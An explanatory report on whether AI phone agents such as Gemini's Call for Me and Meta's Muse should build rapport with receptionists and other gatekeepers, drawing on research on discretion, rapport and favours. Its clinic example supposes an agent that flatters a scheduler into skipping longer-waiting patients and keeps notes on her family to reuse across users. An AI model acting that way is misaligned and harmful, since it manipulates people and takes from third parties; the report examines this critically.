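# Should AI agents build rapport with human gatekeepers to get tasks done?

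## AI agents that deal with people on a user's behalf

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person, its user, by taking actions such as filling in a form, sending an email or paying a bill. Much of this work involves only other software, but some of it requires contacting people by phone or message. An agent might deal with the host at a restaurant with no booking page, a clinic's scheduler, an airline's customer-service desk, or the maintainer who reviews proposed changes to an open-source software project and decides which to merge.

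Gatekeepers often have some freedom to say yes or no, and people are often kinder to callers they like. A good secretary learns the name of the dentist's receptionist and asks about her holiday, which can help the boss get an earlier appointment. An AI agent could do the same for far more people than any secretary serves. Whether it should had little practical importance while software could barely hold a phone conversation, but by the end of 2026 both Google and Meta were offering the public agents that could hold one.

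### The calling products

Google has done this longest. It introduced Duplex, an automated system for phoning local businesses, in May 2018, and Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (November 2026) traces the current product back to it. According to Fortune (2019), a user of the early service would ask for a table for four on Friday, and the software would try Google's online booking partners, then phone the restaurant only if they had nothing. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), the first Duplex systems each learned one kind of job from calls in the same field, so a model trained on restaurant bookings needed a large new set of examples before it could handle another trade. By 2022 Google was using LaMDA, a general language model, on live calls, while ordinary software still tracked the progress of the conversation.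 The present system works from a written description of the job, including the alternatives the user would accept.

That technical change matters for rapport. A system trained for one kind of booking can say little to a host who mentions the weather, but a general language model can chat about the weather, the host's bad knee and football, then return to booking a table for four.

Several smaller products came in between. PhoneArena's *This new Google experiment uses AI to save you a phone call* described Ask for Me, an experiment in which Google's AI phoned garages and nail salons to ask about prices and availability. In November 2025, Google (2025) explained how shoppers in the United States could have its AI call nearby stores to ask whether a product was in stock and whether there were discounts. These calls mostly gathered facts, so the person who answered had little to grant or refuse.

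"Call for Me", which Google launched on 24 September 2026, goes further. It runs on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and is so far available only to paying subscribers in the United States with a Pixel 11 phone. According to Google's support document, as reported in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), Gemini can ask for quotes, book and manage appointments, navigate phone menus and wait on hold. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has Gemini call a restaurant to add a second pizza to an order.

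Google launched Tasks in Gemini in May 2026 as Gemini Spark and renamed it in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). On 17 November Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced that Tasks was now free in six countries, with new features, including calls to businesses, starting in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). As an example, he described wanting an early Friday service appointment for the family car. Gemini phoned the two nearest dealerships at the same time, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to his calendar in under five minutes (Newsroom America, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*). Google's Ask Maps also started calling local businesses for customers that week (Southern, 2026, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling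 Businesses*). The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Only some of them can place calls, but a receptionist in the United States may soon get several calls a day from Gemini.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse sends email, makes purchases and books travel, and it phones businesses to arrange haircuts, check stock or get quotes. Meta widened a test of the calls in mid-September and opened them to paying subscribers on 12 November, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). One Meta researcher wrote that Muse had called customer service, waited on hold, spoken to a human representative and resolved the problem.

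Humans made some of the test calls for Muse, Meta's AI agent. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal post telling staff that Muse could now hand a request to "a trained human agent", a call-centre contractor who would place and complete the call. Meta had turned the option on for half its employees, who could opt out, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). One employee complained that a tester had learned only after the call that a human had made it. *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (TechSpot, 2026) says that Meta tried using contractors because businesses had been hanging up once they realised the caller was an AI. It also says that the experiment fell through, but Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that staff feedback was "overwhelmingly positive"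 and that the feature would be released when it was ready. These reports date from September and do not establish whether contractors place any of the calls that subscribers now pay for.

The episode shows that the caller may be a person. A receptionist who warms to a contractor in a call centre is having an ordinary human conversation, whatever the user believes. From here on, this report considers calls made by software, which are the harder case.

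### The rules the companies state

According to Blake's account of Google's support document, Gemini starts a Call for Me conversation by identifying itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, giving the user's name and saying that it is recording. Before dialling, it shows the user the number, the task and the information it will share, and waits for approval. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any time. Gemini will not call emergency services, do telemarketing, complete financial transactions, or share passwords, card details or health information. Google also caps the number of calls per day.

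Tasks in Gemini has similar limits. The agent does not give out a card number when a restaurant wants a deposit. GeekRadar reports that if a request falls outside the plan the user approved, Gemini ends the call and brings the question back to the user. According to Newsroom America's summary of Woodward's errand, Gemini told the dealerships at the start of the call that it was an AI. Businesses can refuse such calls.

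According to Google's help page for businesses that receive calls made through Search and Maps, Google monitors and records the calls and does not make them late at night or early in the morning. A business can refuse further calls in its profile settings or by telling the caller to stop. The page lists five excluded states: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. In 2019, the list also included Kentucky and Texas, and Google said it wanted to respect state and local law.

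It is less clear what a business is told when Muse calls. The spokesperson promised that the human-caller feature would come with "proper disclosures", but did not specify what they would be or, as Stanciuc points out, who would get them. They could go to the person who answers or to the user who asked for the call, and those two people need to know different things.

Google's rules govern what the agent may reveal, what it may commit the user to, and who has to agree before it dials. They protect the user's money and privacy rather well, and they let the person who answers know what kind of caller this is. They don't cover the agent's manner, so an agent could announce that it is an AI, give the user's name, mention the recording, and then spend four minutes charming the person. They also don't cover what the agent may remember about that person, though the user of Call for Me already keeps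 a full transcript and a recording of every call that an agent could draw on.

### Four parties to every call

At least four parties have a stake in these calls, including the agent and the person who answers. Most of the disagreement about rapport comes from leaving one of them out.

The user wants something. In Woodward's errand, that was an early service appointment on a Friday.

A gatekeeper is the person whose decision controls access to what the user wants, such as an employee at a dealership's service desk. Gatekeepers have their own interests, including getting through the shift, being decent to people and staying out of trouble with their manager. A pleasant caller makes the first two easier.

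A gatekeeper acts for an organisation, such as an employer, an agency or a volunteer project, which writes the rules the gatekeeper applies and bears the consequences of what the gatekeeper grants. A customer-service representative who waives a fee because the caller was charming is giving away the company's money, possibly with its permission, since many companies allow their staff that discretion.

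The fourth party is everyone else who wants the same thing. They are not on the call, and usually nobody on it knows who they are. How much they lose depends on what the gatekeeper gives away. A waived fee takes little from the next customer, but an early Friday slot that goes to Gemini is no longer available to another driver who may have been about to call.

### A cancelled appointment

One example involves all four. When a patient cancels at a specialist clinic with a waiting list, a scheduler fills the gap under a written rule that puts the most urgent patient first and, among equally urgent patients, the one who has waited longest. The rule lets her pass over someone who does not answer the phone or cannot come at short notice, and it gives her some say in how urgent a borderline case is. An AI agent calls to get its user seen sooner. It says at once that it is an AI and for whom it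 is calling.

(a) In the first version, the agent politely gives the scheduler all the facts. It says that the user's symptoms have worsened since the referral and gives the date this began. It adds that the user lives ten minutes away and can come any day with an hour's notice. The agent then thanks the scheduler and hangs up. She marks the case as more urgent, and when a patient cancels on Thursday, she offers the user the slot.

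(b) In the second version, the symptoms have not changed and the agent has no new facts to give. Instead, it jokes about the hold music, sympathises with the scheduler about her difficult morning, and tells her she is the first helpful person it has spoken to all day. She enjoys the call. On Thursday she gives the place to the user, ahead of two equally urgent patients who have waited longer and could also have come.

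(c) The third version is the same as the second, except that the agent keeps notes. It records the scheduler's name, the days she works, her daughter's exams, and the kind of joke she liked. It uses these notes when it calls again next month for the same user, and also when it calls for other users, who start with her goodwill even though she has never heard of them.

In both (a) and (b), the user gets the same Thursday appointment and another patient waits longer as a result. A neutral caller who gave the same facts in a flat, businesslike voice would have done just as well in (a) but got nothing in (b). The user in (b) has therefore received a favour, meaning better treatment than the gatekeeper would have given a neutral caller with the same case. On a plain reading of the clinic's rule, it is also a rule departure, meaning a favour that the scheduler had no authority to grant, though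 she might not see it that way if the clinic's schedulers have always settled close calls by feel.

Version (a) requires an agent to do more than Google's current product permits. Call for Me can book and move appointments, but it may not share health information, which the clinic's rule depends on. The restriction makes sense as privacy protection, but an agent that cannot tell the scheduler about the symptoms loses the one good argument for moving its user up. It can then rely only on flexibility about times, persistence and charm. The agent in the example therefore has its user's permission to pass on medical facts.

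Version (c) is hypothetical. Google says it records calls for quality assurance, which is very different from keeping a file on a scheduler's family. But the step from (b) to (c) is technically small, and it would greatly increase the scale. A secretary who befriends a clinic's scheduler does so for one boss, while an agent with a shared memory could do it once and use that rapport for every patient in the city who uses the same app.

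There is a decent case for the agent even in (b). It told no lies about the patient, gave a tired person a pleasant few minutes, and got its user what the user asked for. A devoted friend or a good private secretary might have done the same, and few people would fault the friend. Is an agent that wins better treatment through rapport simply doing its job well, or is it acquiring influence that it should not have?

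Critics could bring three charges. The first is influence-seeking, because the agent gains more influence over the scheduler's later decisions than the present task needs. The notes in (c) are most open to this charge, but goodwill can outlast a call even without notes. The second is manipulation, meaning the agent influenced the scheduler by getting around her judgement instead of informing it. Whether it did depends largely on what the agent said in (b) and whether the compliment was true. The third is unfairness to the two patients who had waited longer. They could accept that the scheduler was happy to help and that nobody deceived her, and still ask why a stranger's pleasant software should affect who sees the doctor on Thursday.

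## Discretion: what a gatekeeper is free to decide

The agent in the clinic example could get its user an earlier appointment only because the scheduler had some choice about whom to call on Thursday. Discretion is a gatekeeper's freedom to choose among courses of action within the rules, or in practice despite them. Doing nothing counts as a choice, so a scheduler who leaves a message unanswered until the slot is gone has also used her discretion.

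The words "in practice despite them" cover decisions that break the rules but go unchecked. The clinic does not permit its scheduler to skip a patient who has waited longer, but she can do it anyway if nobody ever compares the week's appointments with the waiting list. A caller she likes may benefit from these unchecked decisions as well as from the ones the clinic allows her to make.

### Why frontline staff end up making policy

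Most research on this freedom goes back to Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges effectively make public policy, because citizens experience policy as the decisions these people make in their cases. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in how they do it.

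The argument rests on their working conditions. They never have enough time or colleagues for their cases, and demand grows to meet whatever service they offer. Their agencies' goals are vague or conflicting, and their performance is hard to measure. Most of their clients cannot go elsewhere. Under these conditions, managers cannot settle each decision in advance or check it afterwards, so staff invent shortcuts. They ration their time, sort people into types, and give some types more than others.

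Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Lipsky described welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could apply only the most basic of them, and police officers who could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw in a day. The clerk or officer therefore has to choose which rules to enforce. Officers who dislike their captain can even embarrass the department by enforcing every parking regulation to the letter, which infuriates the public.

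Lipsky thought reformers could not remove discretion and should not want to remove all of it. Much of the work is too complicated for a script, and people want public servants to show compassion for unusual circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. Lipsky listed ingratiation among their reactions, meaning friendliness intended to make the worker like them and so to gain something. Welfare applicants were doing this half a century ago, and an AI agent that jokes about the hold music is doing the same.

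### Judgement and free choice

The word "discretion" covers more than one kind of freedom, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. The ring is the set of standards that limit an official's choice, so saying that an official has discretion is incomplete until we know what those standards are.

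Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order gives the sergeant a standard, but he has to use judgement to apply it because it may be hard to tell who the most experienced men are. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, the order gives him no standard for choosing, and he has strong discretion. A sergeant who picked five men out of spite would still deserve criticism, though he would not have disobeyed the order. Dworkin also noted another weak sense of discretion, in which an official's decision is final because nobody has the authority to overrule it.

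The clinic's scheduler has weak discretion about urgency. She may struggle to compare one patient's worsening pain with another's numbness, but she has to judge who needs the doctor sooner, and a caller's charm is no evidence of that. If two patients are equally urgent and joined the list on the same day, the written rule doesn't decide between them. She then has strong discretion, and could give the place to the patient whose caller she enjoyed talking to without breaking any rule. Having the final say makes the two kinds of discretion easy to confuse, and if nobody checks her decisions, she may come to feel that urgency is whatever she decides.

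Dworkin was arguing against the view, attributed to H. L. A. Hart and other legal positivists, that judges have strong discretion whenever the legal rules give no clear answer. Someone could similarly argue that borderline cases of urgency have no right answer, so the scheduler wrongs nobody by picking the patient she has warmed to. Dworkin would reply that under "most urgent first" she must still look for the most urgent patient, even where competent schedulers would disagree about who that is. That seems right for a clinic, but less obviously so for a restaurant, where the host may have no instruction beyond keeping the tables full.

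### The person who decides

Two schedulers with the same rulebook can treat the same caller differently. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka attributes this to their moral dispositions: how they tend to perceive cases, what they feel in response, and how they understand their job. *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) draws on his eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, where his first day closely resembled the clinic example.

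The agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments, at the start of the season for heating subsidies, and Zacka, the new receptionist, had to turn them away. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka felt sympathy, then an urge to put the man in his place, then said "I'm just doing my job" and moved on. That afternoon a case manager mentioned that a client had missed an appointment, and that Zacka could send her someone without one if he thought the person needed to see her. Within a few hours, his job had gone from greeting people to deciding who got in, with no rule for choosing. Zacka also noticed that he could still tell everyone else he was "just doing my job", which means that a caller who hears this cannot tell whether it is true.

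Each of those impulses can become a habit. The indifferent worker processes cases and keeps a distance, the enforcer looks for people breaking the rules, and the caregiver puts great effort into helping each person. Zacka argued that public servants must be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to individual needs all at once, and that under pressure many settle for part of the job because doing all of it is too hard to bear. *Street-Level Bureaucrats in a Catch-All Bureaucracy*, a study of Dutch frontline workers, suggests treating these as tendencies more than as types of people, since the workers it describes avoided the extremes by mixing them, for instance by "enforcing caringly".

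If Zacka is right, the scheduler was already inclined to treat callers a certain way before the agent rang. A caregiver tends to put the person on the line ahead of people who are not, and a warm conversation strengthens that tendency. An enforcer might hear the same warmth as an attempt to manipulate her. Zacka did not test either prediction.

Neither book is about businesses. Zacka left out for-profit agencies, and Lipsky thought that most low-level workers had less discretion than street-level bureaucrats do. The clinic scheduler fits their accounts well, since she has more callers than appointments and little supervision. A restaurant host fits less well, because diners can eat elsewhere and the owner can see when tables are empty. A customer-service representative may have even less discretion if the company records every call and caps refunds.

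### What moves a decision

Observation can show that staff favour some people over others, but it can't easily show how much any single trait counts, because traits often occur together. For example, students who work hard also tend to get good marks. In *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, Jilke and Tummers avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles whose traits vary independently and at random. They showed each of 349 American teachers three pairs of student profiles and asked which student in each pair they would help if a heavy workload allowed them to help only one.

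Jilke and Tummers distinguished three reasons for thinking a student deserves a teacher's help. The student may have earned it by working hard (earned deservingness), may need it (needed deservingness), or may be likely to succeed, so that the teacher's time is well spent (resource deservingness). Need mattered much more than the other two. Teachers were 34 percentage points more likely to choose a student in the bottom 5% of the class than one in the top 5%, and 15 points more likely to choose one from the middle than one in the top 5%. They were 6 points more likely to choose a hard-working student than a "somewhat lazy" one, and 9 points more likely to choose a student who was neither, so when judging effort they seem to have cared mainly that a student wasn't lazy. They showed no preference for students who were likely to succeed. Belonging to a racial minority, which Jilke and Tummers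 treated as a sign of need, also raised a student's chances.

These are stated intentions, and teachers may like to think of themselves as people who help struggling students. The sample was also partly self-selected, since an email to 7,500 teachers brought only 114 replies and most of the other respondents came through a newsletter. Still, a gap of 34 points is large. The experiment tested only need and merit, and none of the invented students was charming or rude.

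In *The Effect of Clients’ Attributes on Street-level Bureaucratic Outcome*, Jensen (2019) tested whether a person's manner affects how officials judge their offence. Jensen surveyed 402 Danes who enforce drug rules: 216 prison staff, 92 narcotics police, and 94 workers at drop-in centres for drug users. Each read six pairs of short descriptions of people using drugs and chose which incident in each pair was more important to punish. The descriptions varied in legally relevant details, such as the drug, the quantity and the number of earlier offences. They also varied in whether the person was "repentant and tearful" or "upset and testy", and whether the person admitted the offence.

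The table gives some of Jensen's estimates. A negative number means respondents were less inclined to punish, and a number further from zero means the trait mattered more. The numbers are best compared within a column, because each setting had its own statistical model.

| Trait of the person or the offence | Prisons | Police | Drop-in centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repentant and tearful, compared with upset and testy | −0.58 | −1.17 | −1.79 |
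| Small quantity, compared with large | −0.84 | −1.17 | −1.00 |
| One package, compared with several (a sign of dealing) | −0.74 | −0.95 | −0.23 |
| Heroin, compared with hashish | 1.50 | 1.23 | 2.47 |
| Fifth offence, compared with first | 1.63 | 1.60 | 3.40 |

Manner made a difference in all three settings, but admitting the offence made none in any of them. Jensen concluded that the legal factors weighed more overall, and a fifth offence outweighed tears in all three. Still, among the police, manner counted as much as whether the quantity was small or large, and at the drop-in centres it counted for more. Jensen chose this tightly regulated field on the reasoning that if manner mattered there, it would also matter in less regulated ones.

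Respondents also differed from one another, as Zacka's account suggests they would. If the weight they gave to manner follows a bell curve, as Jensen's model assumes, the prison estimates imply that about a quarter of the officers were instead harder on the tearful inmate.

Jensen's result is hard to apply to AI agents because nobody in the descriptions was simply neutral. The gap between tearful and testy people could come from leniency towards the tearful, harshness towards the testy, or both. The result therefore gives an agent good reason not to be testy, but it does not show that being delightful works better than being businesslike. The choices were also hypothetical and concerned whom to punish, whereas the clinic scheduler decides whom to help.

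In older field studies that Jensen reviews, hospital staff spent less time on patients they found uncooperative, and welfare workers gave more guidance to applicants who treated help as a gift than to those who treated it as a right. But the same welfare workers sometimes dealt with unpleasant people faster, just to shut them up.

Fear can also work in a client's favour. Davidovitz and Cohen (2022), in *Which Clients Inspire or Reduce the Trust of Street-Level Bureaucrats?*, point out that staff may bend or break rules for clients they distrust to avoid being harmed, especially when they expect no support from their employer in a confrontation. Their own interviews and focus groups with Israeli teachers and social workers identified seven types of client who raise or lower staff trust: cooperative, honest, familiar, benevolent, aggressive, open and manipulative. Most of these concern manner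 or character, and none is need in Jilke and Tummers's sense. "Familiar" concerns a history between two people, which the agent in version (c) builds with its notes. The scheduler might call the agent "manipulative" if she found out about those notes. Interviews like these are good for discovering what staff notice, but they cannot measure how many patients move up a list because of it.

In *Is It Going Above and Beyond or Breaking the Rules?*, a survey experiment on public opinion with 3,485 people, Wolff described officials who either followed their agency's rules or broke them to help a client, and varied who the client was, how deserving the client seemed and how things turned out. Respondents agreed more with officials who followed the rules. They were more forgiving of rule-breaking when it ended well for the client, and their judgements sometimes depended on the client's race and gender.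 Wolff did not test the effect of manner, and measured approval of officials' decisions, whereas the other researchers studied what influences officials themselves. Because approval depends partly on outcomes, it is hard to use as a guide for the scheduler, who has to choose on Thursday, before anybody knows how either patient will fare.

### Better information, leeway and rule departure

A gatekeeper can come to a decision that suits the caller in three ways, and they raise different problems.

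With better information, the gatekeeper applies the rule's standard to facts she did not have before. Version (a) of the clinic example is a case of this, and the user received no favour, because the clinic's rule made both the worsened symptoms and the user's flexibility relevant.

Preparation alone can do much to improve a meeting with a gatekeeper. For *It takes (at least) two to tango*, Döring, Drathschmidt and Nielsen observed 43 meetings between caseworkers and clients in German social administration offices and interviewed 14 staff. They found that how a meeting went and how it ended depended on how well prepared both sides were, including whether clients understood the procedure and their rights. The sample is small and comes from one city, but the finding is plausible, and an AI agent should be good at bringing the right facts and forms.

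Leeway is the range of decisions that the rules leave open. Suppose the agent's user and another patient are equally urgent and joined the list on the same day. The scheduler enjoyed talking to the agent, so she rings its user first. Or suppose it is the user's turn and nobody answers the phone. She is allowed to go on to the next name, but for this user she tries again ten minutes later. She might also mention to a caller she likes that most cancellations come in before nine on Mondays. None of these favours breaks the clinic's rule.

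Versions (b) and (c) both involve rule departure, because the scheduler gave the user a place that the clinic's rule reserved for someone else. The agent's notes in version (c) do not change what kind of decision she made on Thursday, but they make it easier to get another like it next month.

This division sorts decisions by what the rules permit and ignores the gatekeeper's motives. The drawback is that a decision made for a bad reason can still fall within leeway. Suppose a scheduler marks a borderline case as urgent because she liked the caller. If another scheduler might honestly have marked it the same way, her decision falls within leeway, even though Dworkin would say that her reason should not have counted. But motives are hard to see from outside, and she may not know herself why the case struck her as urgent.

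### When nobody follows the rule

One objection is that real workplaces do not clearly separate using leeway from breaking rules. If the clinic's schedulers have filled gaps by feel for ten years and their manager knows it, version (b) arguably breaks no rule. The written order may no longer be enforced, and the real rule may be that schedulers decide by feel.

Lipsky describes how doctors used their discretion in American veterans' hospitals, which once had to refuse outpatients except those who needed tests or treatment before an expected admission. Doctors who wanted to treat patients without admitting them put them in this exempt category, and very few of those patients were ever admitted. Then the rules changed to allow outpatient care. In five months, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme, while the number in the exempt category fell from 122 to 73, with 51 patients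 moving directly from the exempt category to the programme. The doctors had departed from the written rule on medical grounds, and the administration later adopted much the same practice as policy.

In 1968 Boston's housing authority tried to integrate its public housing projects racially by adopting a rule that applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and that anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the list. Many staff disliked the rule. They told favoured applicants how to have their cases treated as emergencies, stretched the rule's exceptions, and found the lost files of people they wanted to help while other files stayed lost. This was as routine as what the doctors did, but calling it leeway would mean that staff can abolish a rule by ignoring it often enough, even one meant to stop them playing favourites.

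So being routine is not enough to make a practice leeway. A better test is whether the organisation could announce the practice and offer it to everyone with the same case. The veterans' hospitals in effect did so. The housing authority could not have announced that staff would mislay some people's applications. A clinic might well tell patients that its schedulers use their judgement in close cases, which would make many supposed departures leeway. But it would not announce that cancelled appointments go to patients whose callers the schedulers like. A restaurant might readily admit that it finds tables for people the staff like, so the same behaviour can be leeway in one place and a departure in another.

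The test leaves some cases unclear, and an AI agent on the phone is badly placed to resolve them, since it usually knows neither the written rule nor what the staff do in practice. But it does know whether it is complimenting the scheduler or giving her facts about the patient, so it can keep to better information even when it can't tell whether a request is within her leeway. Warmth can still affect whether she believes those facts, because she can't examine a patient over the phone. When the agent tells her that the pain got worse on the third of the month, she may find that easier to believe if she has enjoyed the conversation.

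## Rapport and the exchange of favours

Rapport is a shared sense of attention, warmth and ease between two people in an interaction. A scheduler who believes a caller's facts more readily because she enjoyed the conversation is responding to rapport. This definition draws on *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which describes three components. Mutual attentiveness means that each person takes a close interest in what the other says or does. Positivity is friendliness on both sides. Coordination is the feeling of being "in sync", which shows in smooth turn-taking and few awkward pauses.

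Each of these can occur without the others. Two teenage boys about to fight pay close attention to each other but feel no warmth. Strangers at a busy crossing coordinate their steps but take no interest in one another. Rapport needs some of all three. It belongs to the pair, though one person may be good at creating it.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that what matters most for rapport changes as people get to know each other. At a first meeting, people judge rapport mainly by warmth and attention, and they forgive some clumsiness because strangers can't yet predict each other. Later they care less about constant warmth and more about how smoothly things run. This was a hypothesis based on theories of how relationships develop, but it fits ordinary experience of phone calls. Friendliness may be enough on the first call to a clinic. By the tenth, the scheduler may care less about hearing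 a new joke than about getting the patient's details in the order she has to enter them.

The same paper points out that people can create a feeling of rapport in someone else by showing interest and warmth they do not feel. The scheduler's sense that she and a caller got on therefore doesn't prove that the caller felt the same way. This matters for AI callers, whatever they do or don't feel.

Researchers who study services use a simpler definition. Gremler and Gwinner (2000) described rapport from the customer's side, as an enjoyable interaction with an employee and a personal connection with them. A customer can enjoy a chat with a barista without feeling any connection. In the clinic example, the joke about the hold music makes the call enjoyable, while the notes about the daughter's exams help create a sense of connection. But Gremler and Gwinner studied how customers feel about staff,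 which tells us little about what a member of staff, such as the scheduler, will do for customers.

### Courtesy, ingratiation, friendship and bribery

Courtesy is the good manners people owe to anyone, such as saying please and giving the scheduler time to type. It can be one-sided, since a caller can stay courteous to a rude clerk. Asking "How's your morning going?" is only courtesy at first, but it can begin to build rapport if the scheduler answers honestly and the caller listens.

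Ingratiation, the purposeful friendliness that Lipsky saw among welfare applicants, may produce rapport or put the other person off. It is hard to tell apart from real fondness when a patient rings every month, has grown fond of the scheduler, and knows that this helps. Whether the patient stays as friendly after the treatment ends would be informative, but most people in this position probably could not separate their own motives.

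Friendship lasts, and friends care about each other for their own sake, whereas rapport can begin and end within a four-minute call. A pharmacist and a customer who have chatted across the counter for fifteen years, but have never met anywhere else, have a relationship somewhere between the two.

Bribery means giving someone something of value in return for a decision, and the two people need not like each other. A box of chocolates for a clinic's front desk is harder to classify. It is a thank-you present if a patient brings it after their last appointment, but closer to a bribe if they bring it a week before asking to move up the waiting list, even if nobody mentions the list at the time.

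### Liking, obligation and trust

Rapport could help a caller because the gatekeeper likes the caller, feels she owes the caller something, or trusts what the caller tells her. These reasons often occur together, but they affect different decisions.

*Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971) reports an experiment with sixty women undergraduates. The person making a request seemed either to share the student's attitudes and think well of her, or to disagree with her and think badly of her. Students complied more often with a requester they liked, but only when the request was fairly large. This is plausible, since people will usually do a small favour for a stranger whether or not they like them. If gatekeepers behave similarly, liking will make little difference to whether the scheduler explains how the waiting list works, and more difference to whether she makes an exception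 to it. But one small experiment from half a century ago cannot establish this.

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960) that nearly every society considers people obliged to help, and not harm, those who have helped them. How much a person owes depends partly on how badly they needed the help and whether the giver was free to refuse it. Gouldner also thought that debts help hold relationships together, because people are reluctant to break with someone they still owe.

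In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan tested liking and obligation together. Male students took part in what they thought was a study of art appreciation, alongside another student who was secretly working for Regan. Participants first overheard this man being either pleasant or rude on the phone. During a break, either he or the experimenter brought the participant a soft drink, or nobody did. The man later asked the participant to buy some raffle tickets.

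In Regan's experiment, students who had accepted a drink from the ticket seller bought about twice as many tickets as those who had received nothing. His manner on the phone had only a weak effect. The drink made students like him more, but their liking did not explain how many tickets they bought, so Regan concluded that the drink worked mainly by making them feel obliged.

This suggests that a caller can get something from a gatekeeper who does not particularly like them. In version (b) of the clinic example, the agent gave the scheduler only sympathy and a compliment, and it is debatable whether those create an obligation. If the agent instead rang to give up an appointment its user no longer needed, when the scheduler badly needed openings, she might well feel that she owed it a favour. Regan's students returned the man's favour with their own money, but the scheduler would be returning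 the agent's with a place that belongs to another patient, whom Gouldner's two rules don't cover.

Trust matters even to a gatekeeper who wants to follow the rules exactly, because she often has to rely on what callers tell her. Rapport may not produce much of it. *Generating positive word‐of‐mouth communication through customer‐employee relationships* treats trust in an employee as growing out of a personal connection, care and familiarity. But *The role of rapport in professional services* tested the link in a survey of 121 dental patients and found that rapport was associated with satisfaction and with recommending the dentist, but not with trust. A further analysis suggested that rapport and trust may be linked early on. Perhaps patients who have had several fillings can judge the dentist better by that work than by how pleasant the conversation was. If the same is true of gatekeepers,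 rapport will affect their trust most on a first call, when they know least about the caller.

Trust therefore mainly affects whether the scheduler believes new information. Liking and obligation give her a reason to use her discretion in the caller's favour, or to depart from the rule, even when she has learned nothing new about the patient.

### A phone call before the bargaining

Some of the clearest evidence that small talk changes outcomes comes from email negotiations between strangers, who can't see or hear each other. Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues (1999), in *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically-Mediated Negotiations*, varied whether the two negotiators came from the same university and whether they exchanged personal information. Pairs with neither connection were more likely to end without a deal. The researchers attributed this to how a shared university and personal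 disclosure affected rapport and the negotiation itself.

In *Schmooze or Lose*, Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2002) asked half of their pairs to have a short personal phone conversation before negotiating. These negotiators felt more rapport, planned to be more trusting but no less ambitious, and got better economic results. An earlier version of the paper (2000) reports that this was mainly true of pairs of a man and a woman, so the effect may not be general.

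In a separate experiment, reported in *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology* (Nadler, 2003), law students at Northwestern University each negotiated the purchase of a car by email with a student at Duke. Before starting, 35 of the 72 pairs talked by phone for five to ten minutes, with instructions not to discuss business. Three of those 35 pairs (9%) failed to agree, compared with 14 of the 37 pairs (38%) who had no call.

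In nine of those 14 failures, the last offer would have left both people better off than no deal. None of the three failures after a phone call was like this. The students who had chatted had set themselves equally ambitious targets, so they were not softer bargainers. Nadler attributes the difference to email's lack of tone of voice and facial expression, which leads people to read blunt messages as hostile and become suspicious. Having spoken to the other person, even about nothing much, made them more willing to assume good faith.

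The call let the students hear each other as well as make small talk, so a call without small talk might have helped too. Gatekeepers can already hear an agent that phones them, so Nadler's result applies more directly to agents that email, such as one writing to a software maintainer who has never heard of its user.

The students were also bargaining over their own gains and losses within the exercise. Rapport helped them find deals that both preferred, and nobody outside the negotiation lost anything. This is the best case for small talk, and some calls to businesses resemble it. If a garage has an empty slot on Friday and the agent's user wants one, a friendlier conversation may help the agent find it, which benefits both the garage and the user.

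Repeated contact can help in a similar way. Nadler describes research by Johnston and Waldfogel on thousands of civil lawsuits. Cases settled sooner and went to trial less often when the opposing lawyers had faced each other before. Johnston and Waldfogel thought that these lawyers had learned to communicate accurately with each other, which made it easier to share information. The lawyers didn't have to be friends for this to happen. A client might still wonder whether lawyers who meet often are fighting as hard as they could.

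### Favours that belong to someone else

In the Soviet Union, money was often not enough to get decent meat, a train ticket or a good doctor, so people used personal contacts to obtain such scarce goods and services and to get round formal procedures. Russians called this blat. The sociologist Alena Ledeneva examined it in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), using interviews with people who had practised it. A shop assistant might keep back the best meat for a friend, who could later help the assistant's son see a specialist.

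Ledeneva described these as favours of access to public resources. The shop assistant and her friend did not own the meat and the specialist's time they gave away, which the state was supposed to distribute, and each felt generous in giving them. Ledeneva found that people tended to describe their own dealings as helping a friend and other people's as "blat".

What they said was partly true, because many of these friendships were real, and people who had known each other for years did not keep exact accounts. That distinguished blat from bribery, in which the official names a price and the parties need never meet again. But even when the affection was real, shoppers at the back of the queue still found that the meat had gone.

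The official Soviet system worked so badly that many people could not have lived decently without blat, and Ledeneva argued that blat helped to keep the economy running as well as undermining it. Most people would not condemn a mother who got medicine through a friend at the pharmacy. But access depended on whom you knew, so people without useful friends had to manage with what was left.

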